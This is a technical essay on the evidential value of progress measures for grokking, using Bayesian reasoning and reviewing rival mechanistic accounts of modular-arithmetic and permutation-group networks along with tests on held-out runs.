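| 2 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 50% |

This calculation does not depend on when a measure was designed. A team that wrote down five measures before training and then published whichever one led would also get 1.5. The result would be 4.5 for a team that devised a single measure after seeing the training curve but did not use the curve to shape it.

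Full reporting removes the penalty because the reader can count the failures. With five independent measures, each lead multiplies the odds by 4.5 and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or one eighth. Four leads out of five give a ratio of about 51, and three give 1.4. Two give 0.04, which is strong evidence against the claim, although a team with that result could still have published only one of its successes.

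The case is harder if a team tried one measure, saw it lead and stopped, but would have tried four others if it had failed. By Bayes' rule the ratio is still 4.5, because the evidence is that this particular measure led. Mayo would disagree, because she judges a test by how often the whole procedure would mislead, and that procedure includes the four untried measures. The disagreement rarely matters in practice, because readers seldom know which measure came first.

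Nanda recalls having many progress measures, all of which showed progress before grokking. If each measure had a 0.2 probability of leading without a gradually growing circuit, five independent leads would give a ratio of about 1,800. But measures computed from the same checkpoints are not independent, and if all of them lead, 0.2 may be far too low. If almost any measure would lead with probability 0.8 even without such a circuit, five leads give a ratio of only 1.8.

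### What new seeds add

The obvious remedy is to freeze the measure and apply it to networks trained from new random starting points, or seeds. If the runs are independent, each success multiplies the odds by 4.5. Four successes multiply them by about 410, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to 99.8 per cent. The original selection hardly matters by then, because nobody chose the measure for its performance on the new runs.

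Independence between runs is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that a measure leads in every run or in none because of how it is built. The first run then shows which kind it is, and later runs must agree, so the ratio stays at 4.5 however many successes follow the first. If the researchers also used the first run to pick the measure from five candidates, the reader's probability stays at 60 per cent and new seeds add nothing.

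Even a modest risk of such an artefact limits how much extra seeds can confirm the claim. Suppose that, if the claim is false, there is a 10 per cent chance that the measure leads in every run by construction, and that otherwise it leads by luck in one run out of nine. The probability of a lead in a single run is still 0.2, but four successes now give a ratio of 6.6 instead of 410, and more seeds could never raise it above 10.

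*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) suggests that the danger is real. Golwala trained networks to multiply modulo 97 from eight seeds and recorded when three signals crossed thresholds fixed beforehand on a separate run. The first signal was the ratio of the distance between different answers' internal representations to the spread among examples of the same answer. It crossed its threshold before the jump in all eight runs, by 950 steps on average. The overall size of the weights crossed its threshold after the jump in all eight. A running average of the gradient crossed before the jump in three runs and after it in five.

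Altogether the signals led in 11 of 24 cases, or 46 per cent. If the cases had been independent, each with that probability, a given signal would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of leading in either all eight runs or none. Two of the three signals did one or the other. Whether a signal led therefore depended much more on the signal than on the seed.

Changing the task had a larger effect. When Golwala trained a bigger network to combine permutations of five objects, the size of the weights crossed its threshold 12,600 steps before the jump. This was a single run, but it reversed the pattern seen in all eight seeds of the multiplication task. Testing on new tasks and kinds of network can therefore reveal a dependence that testing on new seeds would miss.

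Golwala's figures also give a check on the value of 0.2. If an arbitrary measure leads nearly half the time, a more cautious likelihood ratio for a single lead is 0.9/0.46, or about 2, which raises even odds to a probability of 66 per cent. The check is rough because three signals are not a random sample of measures, and something may well have been growing in these networks.

Fresh runs can still expose a bad measure if they differ from the earlier runs in the right way. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, the spectral indicator that failed its confirmation test had earlier shown a lead of 34,200 steps, but it was mainly detecting the experimenters' own interventions.

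### How many measures there are to choose from

Five candidates is a low figure by current standards. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, sort existing progress measures for grokking into four families, based on Fourier components, weights, kernels (which describe how similarly a network treats two inputs) and internal representations. They add several diagnostic measures of their own. One is the smallest number of random dimensions in which a network's representations of different answers usually remain separable. Other candidates include:

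- the share of inactive neurons, which *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) proposes as a way to forecast grokking;
- the overall size of the weights, the entropy of their magnitudes, and a form of local complexity, which is the change in the network's output after setting 10 per cent of the weights to zero, all of which *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) uses for comparison;
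- O-information, a quantity that is positive when neurons mostly repeat one another's information and negative when the information lies mostly in their combinations, from *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024);
- spectral entropy, or how evenly a layer's activity is spread over independent directions, which *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) presents as the quantity behind grokking;
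- a "defect" in the geometry of the loss as a function of the weights, from *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026).

These quantities do not all change at the same time, so a researcher who wants one that changes before test accuracy jumps has a good chance of finding it. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) studied effective rank, roughly the number of directions that an embedding uses. In small networks for modular arithmetic, it finished falling at least 10,000 steps after the jump. Truong contrasts this with another group's measure of how well Fourier components are synchronised, which reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before the jump.

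Each measure also requires its own choices. The defect counts as a signal when its median exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed floor of 20. Golwala's distance ratio has to reach 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. The studies also define the start of grokking differently. Truong uses the first step with 90 per cent test accuracy, Golwala uses the first with 95 per cent, and the study of the defect requires 98 per cent in three consecutive checks. Ten measures, three thresholds and three definitions of grokking would already give 90 possible analyses, though many would give similar results.

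Small changes of this kind can alter a result. Truong found that the delay between grokking and compression ranged from 0.65 to 1.46 times the time to grok, depending on how close the rank had to come to its final value. In an early analysis with five settings for weight size, weight size and the time of compression had a correlation of 0.95. With nine settings the correlation was 0.29, and Truong withdrew the earlier interpretation.

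### A direct test of analytic choices

The most thorough evidence on this problem comes from finished language models. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined whether companies could rely on circuit analysis, which identifies the set of connections in a model that produces a behaviour, when they document AI systems for European regulators. The test case was GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, which had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. Several automatic methods can search such a model for the circuit behind this behaviour.

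Mahale varied seven choices: the search method, the method of removing connections, the altered sentences used for comparison, the metric, the rule for the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that selected the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Before the main experiment, Mahale fixed the plan and a deterministic rule for turning each circuit into a short statement of which layers perform the computation and how widely it is spread.

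One search method crashed on every attempt, leaving 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 yielded a circuit. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 per cent) was that the work happens in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5 per cent) was that it happens in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections.

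The metric was the most influential choice, but 59.4 per cent of pairs still disagreed when it was fixed. Some of them disagreed because their circuits differed in size. When Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the figure fell to 27.1 per cent. Circuits of equal size also agreed with one another more often than random ones did, so the searches were finding real structure.

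Fixing the seed, by contrast, reduced the disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point. So an analyst who repeated one analysis with all five seeds could have got consistent answers that another reasonable analyst would have contradicted. Repeating one measure on similar training runs has the same weakness.

Mahale studied one model and one task, and the size rule discarded over half the combinations, very unevenly across metrics. The 73.2 per cent figure should not be applied to modular addition, where Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a much smaller network by hand and confirmed the key frequencies by deleting them. But the study shows that a team claiming "any competent analyst would have done the same" needs evidence, even if it tried only one analysis.

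### Estimating the attempts that nobody recorded

Published material gives a minimum of eight for the number of quantities tried. Together, the 2022 write-up and the 2023 paper on modular addition mention restricted loss, three versions of excluded loss, the Gini coefficient, the sum of squared weights, the fitted cosine coefficients, and accuracy using only the key frequencies. The Gini coefficient gave no clear early signal. Its inclusion is a little reassuring, because a team hiding failures would have had reason to leave it out.

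The literature gives a looser guide to the maximum. Most of the measures listed above did not exist in 2022, so Nanda cannot have tried them in their published form, but they show how many quantities an inventive researcher could have come up with. The calculation should use a smaller number than a simple count, because measures that track nearly the same thing succeed or fail together. If five measures always agreed, trying all five would be the same as trying one, and the ratio would stay at 4.5.

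With the illustrative probabilities, two independent candidates are enough to bring the ratio below 3, and four are enough to bring it below 2. A reader who finds it plausible that a team considered four or more distinct measures should therefore treat a single reported lead as weak evidence, even without knowing the exact number of measures.

A record would be better than the guess. Mahale proposes that anyone who presents a circuit as evidence should list the defensible analyses, cite a source for each option, run them all and report how many agree. Researchers could do the same with progress measures, since the checkpoints already exist. They would run every listed measure on the same checkpoints, including those of networks that never generalise, and publish how many lead and how many give false alarms. These counts would not depend on which measure the researchers preferred.

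### Are the probabilities invented?

One objection is that nobody measured the 0.9 or the 0.2, so the result of 82 per cent is only a guess. Howson accepts a version of this. He thinks a single number for the initial odds would usually be too precise, and that even a range with exact endpoints would be. The physicist Harold Jeffreys, whose approach he follows, was content at that stage to rank hypotheses by simplicity. Howson thinks some inferences are indeterminate, and that making them look exact does not help.

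The calculation can still show which studies are worth more. Suppose the probability of a lead is anywhere from 0.7 to 0.95 if the formation claim is true, and anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 if it is false:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Confidence from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five independent measures led | 1.03 to 2.4 | 51% to 71% |
| The only measure tried led | 1.4 to 9.5 | 58% to 90% |
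| One frozen measure led in four independent runs | 3.8 to 8,100 | 79% to over 99.9% |

The ranges overlap, but the order of the rows stays the same whenever a lead is more likely if the claim is true. Picking the best of five gives a lower ratio than a single attempt, and four independent successes give a higher one. A researcher can therefore choose between these designs without agreement on the exact probabilities.

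Strong evidence also makes the initial odds less important. With a ratio of 4.5, a sceptic who starts at 20 per cent ends at 53 per cent, while a supporter who starts at 80 per cent ends at 95 per cent. With a ratio of 410, they end at 99.0 and 99.9 per cent. The restricted-loss curve from the original run is much weaker evidence than that. Its weight depends mostly on how probable an equally long lead would be if the formation claim were false. Estimating that probability requires considering what else might have produced the curve.

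## Checking whether a rival mechanism would give the same curve

Even if a team predicted the whole restricted-loss curve exactly before training, that would be no reason to prefer their mechanism to a rival that produces the same curve, because the likelihood ratio between the two would be 1. The rival considered so far was a circuit that formed suddenly. Other rival mechanisms also involve gradual growth, but of something different, and researchers have proposed some for two of the tasks on which networks grok.

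### Groups, representations and cosets

One dispute concerns networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects, a task on which Power and colleagues had already seen grokking. For a smaller example, three books on a shelf can be rearranged in six ways, counting the one that moves nothing, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the six. These rearrangements form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the same set. One member must change nothing, every member must have an opposite that undoes it, and the way a longer chain is bracketed must not change the result.

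A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for the members combined. For the books, each rearrangement gets a 3 × 3 matrix with a 1 in row *j*, column *i* if the book in place *i* moves to place *j*, and 0 everywhere else. Every column adds up to 1, so these matrices contain some redundancy. Removing it leaves 2 × 2 matrices that turn and flip an equilateral triangle, so that its corners move as the books do. Mathematicians call this the standard representation. The simpler sign representation assigns +1 to a rearrangement made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number.

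A coset is built from a subgroup, which is a smaller group inside the group. Two of the six rearrangements leave the third book where it is, and these two form a subgroup. Following each of them with the same further rearrangement gives a coset. The six rearrangements fall into three cosets, according to where the third book ends up.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks combine permutations by multiplying matrices. Their main network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and trained on 40 per cent of the 14,400 pairs of permutations of five objects. To combine *a* and *b*, the proposed algorithm takes three steps:

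1. The input weights convert *a* and *b* into their matrices, ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. The neurons multiply these to get ρ(*ab*), the matrix of the combined permutation.
3. For each candidate answer *c*, the output weights multiply by the matrix that undoes *c* and add up the diagonal entries. This sum, called the character, is largest when *c* = *ab*.

Fourier multiplication is the special case in which every matrix is a rotation by wₖ*a*, and the character is then 2cos(wₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

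Chughtai and colleagues tracked these quantities during training:

- logit similarity, which is the correlation between the network's scores and the characters, for each of the six representations other than the one that assigns 1 to everything;
- the share of the input and output weights that each representation accounts for;
- the same share for the neurons' activity, split into parts that depend on *a*, on *b* and on *ab*;
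- restricted loss, which keeps only the 17 directions of neuron activity that belong to ρ(*ab*) in the two representations the finished network uses;
- excluded loss, which removes those directions;
- the sum of the squared weights, and the ratio of test loss to restricted loss.

The sign representation appeared in the scores at around epoch 250 and the standard one at around epoch 50,000. Each appeared in the weights and neurons at about the same time, which Chughtai and colleagues counted as further evidence for their algorithm. They divided the run into memorisation (up to epoch 2,000), circuit formation (2,200 to 87,000) and cleanup (87,000 to 120,000), and placed grokking in the cleanup. They inferred from the two losses that the network had moved smoothly from memorising to generalising, and that the circuit had formed well before test loss dropped.

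Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up with 128 networks for five objects and 100 for six in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024). They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where it only means multiplying +1s and −1s. They noticed that a typical neuron's input weights took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

The three books show how a network can use such neurons, for example to check whether the third book ends up in place 1. The first rearrangement moves that book to some place *k*, and the second moves the book in some place *m* to place 1. The third book therefore ends up in place 1 exactly when *k* = *m*. If the places have the values 1, 0 and −1, one neuron can subtract the value of *m* from the value of *k* and output the result if it is positive. A partner neuron with the opposite signs covers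 the negative results. If either one fires, the third book does not end up in place 1, and the output weights favour the answers that put it elsewhere. With enough neurons for every combination of book and place, only the right answer is never marked down. For five objects there are 25 combinations.

### Why the measures rise on both accounts

The share of the weights that the standard representation accounts for was bound to rise even if the network learned cosets and never multiplied a matrix:

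1. With five objects, the standard representation has 4 × 4 matrices, whose 16 entries span 16 of the 120 dimensions in which a neuron's input weights can vary. At the start, the weights are random and the representation accounts for about 16/120 of them, or 13 per cent.
2. Training makes a neuron's weights depend only on where one particular object goes. The weight is *v*₁ if it goes to place 1, *v*₂ if it goes to place 2, and so on.
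3. In the column of the permutation's grid that belongs to this object, one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. The weight therefore equals *v*₁ times the first entry plus *v*₂ times the second, and so on. A record of cosets is already a weighted sum of matrix entries.
4. Once the average is subtracted, this sum lies entirely within the standard representation, so the share approaches 100 per cent for such neurons.

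In the main network of Chughtai and colleagues, the standard representation accounted for 93 per cent of the input weights at the end of training, and the sign representation for the other 7 per cent. Neurons for even and odd permutations, which also form two cosets, would produce that 7 per cent.

Logit similarity has the same problem. Suppose the network scores each candidate *c* by counting how many objects *c* and *ab* send to the same place. If they agree on *m* objects, the character of the standard representation is *m* − 1, so the count and the character are perfectly correlated. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. Restricted loss would also fall, because the 17 directions it keeps include the information about where *ab* sends each object.

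The coset account does not fully explain why each neuron concentrated on a single representation, since cosets of some subgroups spread over several. Stander and colleagues observed that the values for the different cosets cancelled out all the other representations, but they could not explain why. The older account explains this better because it treats each representation as a separate circuit.

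Their case against matrix multiplication also included evidence that didn't depend on the curves. If two neurons responded to the same coset, their output weights had an average correlation of 0.81. For neurons that responded only to related subgroups, which often share a representation, the correlation was close to zero. The network therefore grouped its neurons by coset, not by representation. Chughtai and colleagues had seen clusters of cosets in a plot of their network's input weights, but the subgroups differed between runs, and they doubted that the pattern meant anything.

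### A third account

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues concluded that both teams had correctly described single neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the network does the multiplication in step 2. The coset account allowed many values for the weights, including some that would work badly because the sums would also come close to zero for the wrong pairs.

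The missing structure was what Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set, a set of points that the matrices of a representation rearrange among themselves. For the three books, these are the three corners of the triangle, and for five objects, they are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron uses a pair of these points, and a complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair. The weights are then sums of entries from a single representation, as one team had found. They are also constant on cosets, as the other team had found, because the permutations that fix a given point form a subgroup. Wu and colleagues proved that weights with both properties must come from a ρ-set.

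The new account also explained why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one of the same size, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. The smallest ρ-set has five points for the standard representation and ten for the other, so the circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively. The difference in frequency was already known, but it is still useful evidence because matrix size had failed to explain it.

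To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without running every input. A better explanation should allow a higher guarantee with less computation. On 100 networks for five objects, the coset program guaranteed 0 per cent accuracy every time. The ρ-set program guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks and took about a third of the time needed to check every input. It guaranteed nothing for most of the others, and many of those networks lacked part of the proposed structure.

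The dispute is only partly settled. The ρ-set account is the best available for roughly half of these networks, and Wu and colleagues do not claim to understand the rest. They also caution that the coset program's failure is weak evidence against cosets, because they may have translated the coset account too pessimistically.

Wu and colleagues also found that Stander and colleagues' interventions did not single out the coset account. Stander and colleagues had altered their networks in several ways to confirm that account. In one test, they let neurons output the absolute value of a negative sum instead of zero. The loss fell, which they thought the matrix account could not explain. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. These networks cannot use the coset algorithm, because 53 is prime and the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only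 zero. Every change still had an effect in the same direction as before. The interventions would have counted against the coset account only if they had failed.

### Clock and pizza

Modular addition has a similar pair of rival mechanisms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at a constant value. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles. The networks with ordinary attention seemed to use Fourier multiplication, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm because it adds angles. Those with constant attention seemed to use a different method, the pizza algorithm.

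The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. The scores for a candidate *c* at frequency *k* show the same weakness:

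- clock: cos(wₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- pizza: |cos(wₖ(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(wₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is 1 when *a* = *b* and close to 0 when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite on the circle. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues distinguished the two algorithms in several ways. One measure, distance irrelevance, is low if the score of the right answer depends strongly on *a* − *b*. It was 0.17 for their main pizza network and 0.85 for their main clock network. Another measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how the scores respond to small changes in the two inputs. These responses should match in a pizza network but generally not in a clock network, and their average similarity was 99 per cent in the pizza network and 33 per cent in the clock network. When the team kept only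 one circle at a time, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*.

Restricted loss does not distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. The extra factor in the pizza formula averages 2/π, or about 0.64, over all pairs. Restricting a pizza network's scores to waves in *a* + *b* therefore leaves 0.64 × cos(wₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)), a scaled-down clock formula, so restricted loss falls as either circuit grows. The restriction also hides the pizza algorithm's weakness on pairs of numbers opposite each other on the circle, because it gives those pairs the same average factor as all the others.

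*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) questions whether the clock and pizza algorithms are really distinct. It describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how a number's remainders after several divisions can identify it. In one pizza network that adds modulo 59, the neurons for frequency 15 responded to numbers about four apart, since 59/15 is about 3.93. Each frequency narrows the answer to an evenly spaced set of candidates, and combining the frequencies leaves only one. The paper reports the same pattern in a clock network.

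Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, went further and argued that the clock does not occur naturally. They proved that if each neuron in the first layer receives one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*, with phases that follow the symmetry of addition, the layer's input at each frequency forms either a disc, as in the pizza algorithm, or a torus, but not the clock's circle. They also downloaded trained networks from the original study and found the disc in both the clock network and the pizza network. Two dimensions accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in each network at the frequency they examined.

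This result is compatible with the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the networks' scores and gradients, because the two networks could start from the same disc and process it differently. But the result casts doubt on whether the networks multiply sines and cosines, as the clock algorithm requires. Restricted loss can't help resolve that doubt, because Nanda and colleagues calculated it from the final scores.

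### Broad and specific claims

The earlier illustrative numbers show how a curve shared by two mechanisms should affect a reader's confidence in each. Suppose the reader starts with 25 per cent on the clock, 25 per cent on the pizza and 50 per cent on no gradually growing Fourier structure. An early fall in restricted loss has probability 0.9 in the first two cases and 0.2 in the third. After seeing that fall, the reader should have 41 per cent on each algorithm and 18 per cent on neither. The clock becomes more probable only because it is now more probable that some Fourier structure grows gradually. However many such curves the reader sees, confidence in the clock should not exceed 50 per cent, because each curve supports the pizza equally.

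| Claim about modular addition | Rival | Does restricted loss separate them? | What else bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few Fourier frequencies gradually come to carry the answer | A sudden change, or memorisation alone | Yes, if unused frequencies serve as a control | Fitted cosine coefficients at each checkpoint |
| The scores follow the clock formula | The pizza formula | No | Distance irrelevance, and how well each formula fits the scores |
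| The neurons multiply sines and cosines | Neurons that start from the pizza's disc | No | The shape of the first layer's input |

We can make a similar broad claim about the group task. On all three accounts, the weights come to concentrate on a few representations, and the curves are evidence that this began before grokking, but not that the network multiplies matrices.

Defenders of progress measures can fairly reply that Nanda and colleagues did not rely on the curves alone, because they found their algorithm in the weights and confirmed it with ablations before they had any measures. Their fit to the final scores also counts against the pizza algorithm. If a network's scores followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula could account for only about 8/π², or 81 per cent, of their variance, but it accounted for 95 per cent in the network they studied. However, the fit does not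 show how the neurons computed those scores.

The evidence is less convincing for the group task. Chughtai and colleagues listed four lines of evidence: the scores matched the characters, the weights matched the representations, the neurons contained ρ(*ab*), and removing the relevant directions destroyed performance. When they deleted the standard representation of *ab* from the neurons, the loss rose to 7.55, well above the 4.79 expected from guessing evenly among 120 answers. But those directions also hold the information about cosets, so deleting them would ruin a network that used cosets too.

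Even recovering ρ(*ab*) from the neurons is weaker evidence of multiplication than it seems. If the neurons record where *ab* sends each object, they contain every entry of its permutation matrix, and a change of coordinates turns those entries into the standard representation. Combining several lines of evidence strengthens the case against a rival only if at least one of them could have exposed it. All four lines of evidence here were good evidence against memorisation, but none could distinguish multiplication from a mechanism that uses cosets.

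Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that this kind of gap is common in mechanistic interpretability. They reviewed ten papers, chosen to cover different methods, and none had a section stating the assumptions under which its results would identify a cause. Five treated a successful check, such as an ablation, as support for a causal claim without discussing those assumptions separately. The sample is too small and selective to show how common the problem is, but the group dispute fits the pattern.

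Some of these disputes could be tested with a better choice of measure. Researchers could calculate distance irrelevance at every checkpoint to see whether a network starts with one algorithm and moves to the other. For the group task, Stander and colleagues already measure how closely each neuron's weights follow cosets. In a typical run, this measure changed abruptly as test loss approached its final low value. The share explained by representations rose much earlier in the main run of Chughtai and colleagues, but the two measures came from different networks. Calculating both on the same checkpoints would show whether neurons settle on a representation before they settle on cosets, which neither original curve could reveal.

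## Testing the unchanged measure on runs that played no part in its design

A measure that could tell two mechanisms apart still has to work on networks its designers had not studied. A held-out run is a training run that had no influence on the measure's formula, parameters or thresholds. A measure is frozen if researchers fix all three before they look at the test runs. A good test needs both a held-out run and a frozen measure, because testing on a new run proves little if someone refits the measure to it.

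Held-out runs can share nearly everything or very little with the design run, the run the designers had already seen. The table lists them from most to least similar.

| What is new | What researchers must freeze | How information can leak back |
|---|---|---|
| The random seed | The formula, the threshold, and the rule for finding run-specific numbers such as key frequencies | Someone reads those numbers from the finished test network, or draws phase boundaries on its curves |
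| The hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, the weight decay and the amount of training data) | The same, plus any correction for the setting | Someone picks the range of settings after seeing where the measure works |
| The task or the architecture (the type and layout of the network) | The same, plus a procedure for translating the measure | Someone redesigns the measure for each new task until it leads |
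| The phenomenon | The hypothesis and the behaviour that follows from it | Someone trains many variants and explains whichever odd behaviour turns up |

Success counts for more further down the table, because an artefact of the measure's construction can repeat itself with every new seed.

### New seeds

The test closest to the original run repeats the training with different random numbers. Nanda and colleagues did this four times with the modular-addition network. Restricted loss began to fall before test loss in every run. Memorisation ended at around epoch 1,400 in all of them, as in the main run, but the later phases came at different times, so the team set the boundaries of those phases separately for each network.

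Only the measure's formula stayed fixed, because the team read the key frequencies from each network's final output weights. This guaranteed where restricted loss would start and end in the new runs too. Only the path in between could have gone against the prediction, and the team recorded no threshold for when restricted loss counts as falling. Four successes out of four are also compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 40 per cent.

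Because the frequencies differ from run to run, researchers can fix a rule for choosing them in advance instead of a list, such as taking every frequency whose share of the logits passes a set level at epoch 3,000. If a network then ended up using other frequencies, restricted loss for the chosen ones would not reach zero. The version of excluded loss that takes the largest value over all 56 frequencies would serve the same purpose without a list.

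Wang, Ying and Kanamori ran a stricter test in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They trained two-layer transformers to add modulo 97 for up to 6,000 steps and tried to detect grokking from the networks' outputs. Every two steps, they recorded the probability the network gave to the right answer on each of 100 training examples. They then fitted a linear rule to how the spread of these values changed over a window of steps, usually 500. The rule's error, which they call the reconstruction residual, grows when the outputs change in a way the rule cannot fit. The method raises an alarm when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two windows in a row.

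The team set these numbers by rule of thumb, without tuning them on the runs used for testing. They then applied the alarm to 17 runs from four new seeds, trained with several strengths of weight decay. Five of the networks grokked and 12 had not generalised by step 6,000. The team left out networks that generalised without a long delay.

The residual ranked the runs well. The AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the other kind, was about 0.93. That corresponds to 56 of the 60 possible pairs. But a ranking needs all the runs to be finished, while an alarm has to sound during a run, and there the results were much weaker:

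- The alarm sounded before grokking in four of the five runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps. In the fifth it sounded afterwards.
- It also sounded in six of the 12 runs that did not grok.

An alarm was therefore 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely in a run that would grok as in one that would not. It raised the odds that a run would grok from 5:12 to 4:6. These figures are uncertain because there were so few runs. The 95 per cent intervals are 28 to 99 per cent for the detection rate and 21 to 79 per cent for the false alarm rate.

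Changing the threshold could not eliminate both missed grokking runs and false alarms. With a single window at five times the baseline, the alarm caught all five grokking runs but also went off in 11 of the other 12. At 20 times the baseline, it went off in three of those 12 but caught two of the five grokking runs.

Wang and colleagues also tested the same alarm on four seeds they had used before. It detected none of five grokking runs and gave no false alarms in 11 others. If the true detection rate were the same for both sets of seeds, a difference as large as four of five versus none of five would occur about 5 per cent of the time. Refitting the threshold to each set would have hidden this instability.

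The lead is also less impressive than it sounds. With the weight decay that usually produced grokking, the networks reached 99 per cent test accuracy at step 3,398 on average. The alarm needs two full windows, so it can hardly go off before step 1,000. An alarm at a random step between those two points would have a median lead of about 1,200 steps. A long lead is evidence of a useful signal only if the alarm rarely goes off in runs that never grok.

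### New hyperparameters

Changing a hyperparameter often changes when a network groks, so researchers can test whether a measure forecasts the timing. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) attempts this with a formula for the delay between fitting the training set and generalising.

Their argument concerns *V*, the sum of the squared weights. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. If the gradient contributes little, *V* shrinks by a factor of about e^(−2ηλ) per step. Let V_mem be its value when the network first fits its training data, and suppose that the network generalises when *V* has fallen to a critical value V\*. Then

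delay = ln(V_mem / V\*) / (2κηλ)

The factor κ corrects for AdamW, under which *V* shrinks only about a quarter as fast as this argument implies. Nobody has derived κ from theory, so Truong and colleagues measured it.

The values κ = 0.252 and V\* = 2,501 come from ten runs, all with η = 0.001, λ = 1 and a modulus of 97. In a typical run with these settings, V_mem was about 11,900, which gives a forecast delay of about 3,100 steps. Halving the weight decay would double this forecast if V_mem stayed the same.

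They kept both numbers fixed and applied the formula to 26 transformer runs with other learning rates and weight decays. The longest delay was 41 times the shortest, and the forecasts were off by 17.7 per cent on average. Runs with identical settings differed by about 20 per cent because of their seeds, so another formula could hardly have been much more accurate.

Truong and colleagues also tried replacing V\* with the value at which *V* settles after grokking. This version had a larger average error, 32.8 per cent, and, like restricted loss, it needs information from the end of the run. Only the version with a fixed V\* amounts to a prediction in the philosophers' sense. It needs just V_mem and the settings, so someone could have made the forecast as soon as a network had fitted its training data.

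A small error doesn't show that the size of the weights controls the timing, though. The formula depends directly on the learning rate and weight decay but only logarithmically on V_mem, so most of the 41-fold range must come from those two settings. Earlier researchers had already found that the delay is roughly inversely proportional to each of them. Someone could therefore forecast the delays without measuring any weights, by scaling the average delay of the ten calibration runs by 1/(ηλ). The formula's forecasts would be evidence about the weights only if they were more accurate than these.

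The interventions by Truong and colleagues bear on this more directly. They let networks fit the training data and then changed the rest of the training:

| Change after fitting the training data | Networks that grokked within 30,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 |
| Weight decay switched off | 0 of 3 |
| *V* held constant by rescaling the weights after every step | 0 of 3 |
| All weights multiplied once by 0.9 | 3 of 3 |

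In the first three rows, none of the six changed networks grokked, while all three untouched ones did. If the changes had made no difference and any three of these nine networks had been equally likely to grok, the chance of getting exactly the three untouched ones would be 1 in 84. So in this set-up, grokking depended on the weights continuing to decline.

The last row is harder to reconcile with the formula. Multiplying all weights by 0.9 immediately lowers *V* by 19 per cent, which should bring grokking forward by ln(1/0.81)/(2κηλ), or about 420 steps. The median change was a delay of 80 steps, with a 95 per cent interval from 353 steps earlier to 419 steps later. The forecast lies just outside that interval, but three pairs of runs are too few to be conclusive. Truong and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that rescaling shortens the weight vector without changing its direction.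 They find that grokking also requires the vector to turn by about 47 degrees from where it pointed when the network fitted its training data. In the six runs that failed, it had turned by only 10 to 13 degrees.

All the runs in the forecasting test had grokked, so the formula predicts the timing of generalisation only for networks that do generalise. With λ = 0.01 the networks did not grok within 50,000 steps. This is consistent with the formula, which would put the delay at around 300,000 steps if V_mem were similar. With λ = 2 the formula predicts a short delay, yet some networks failed to generalise fully. Truong and colleagues suggest that such strong weight decay shrinks the weights before the network has finished memorising.

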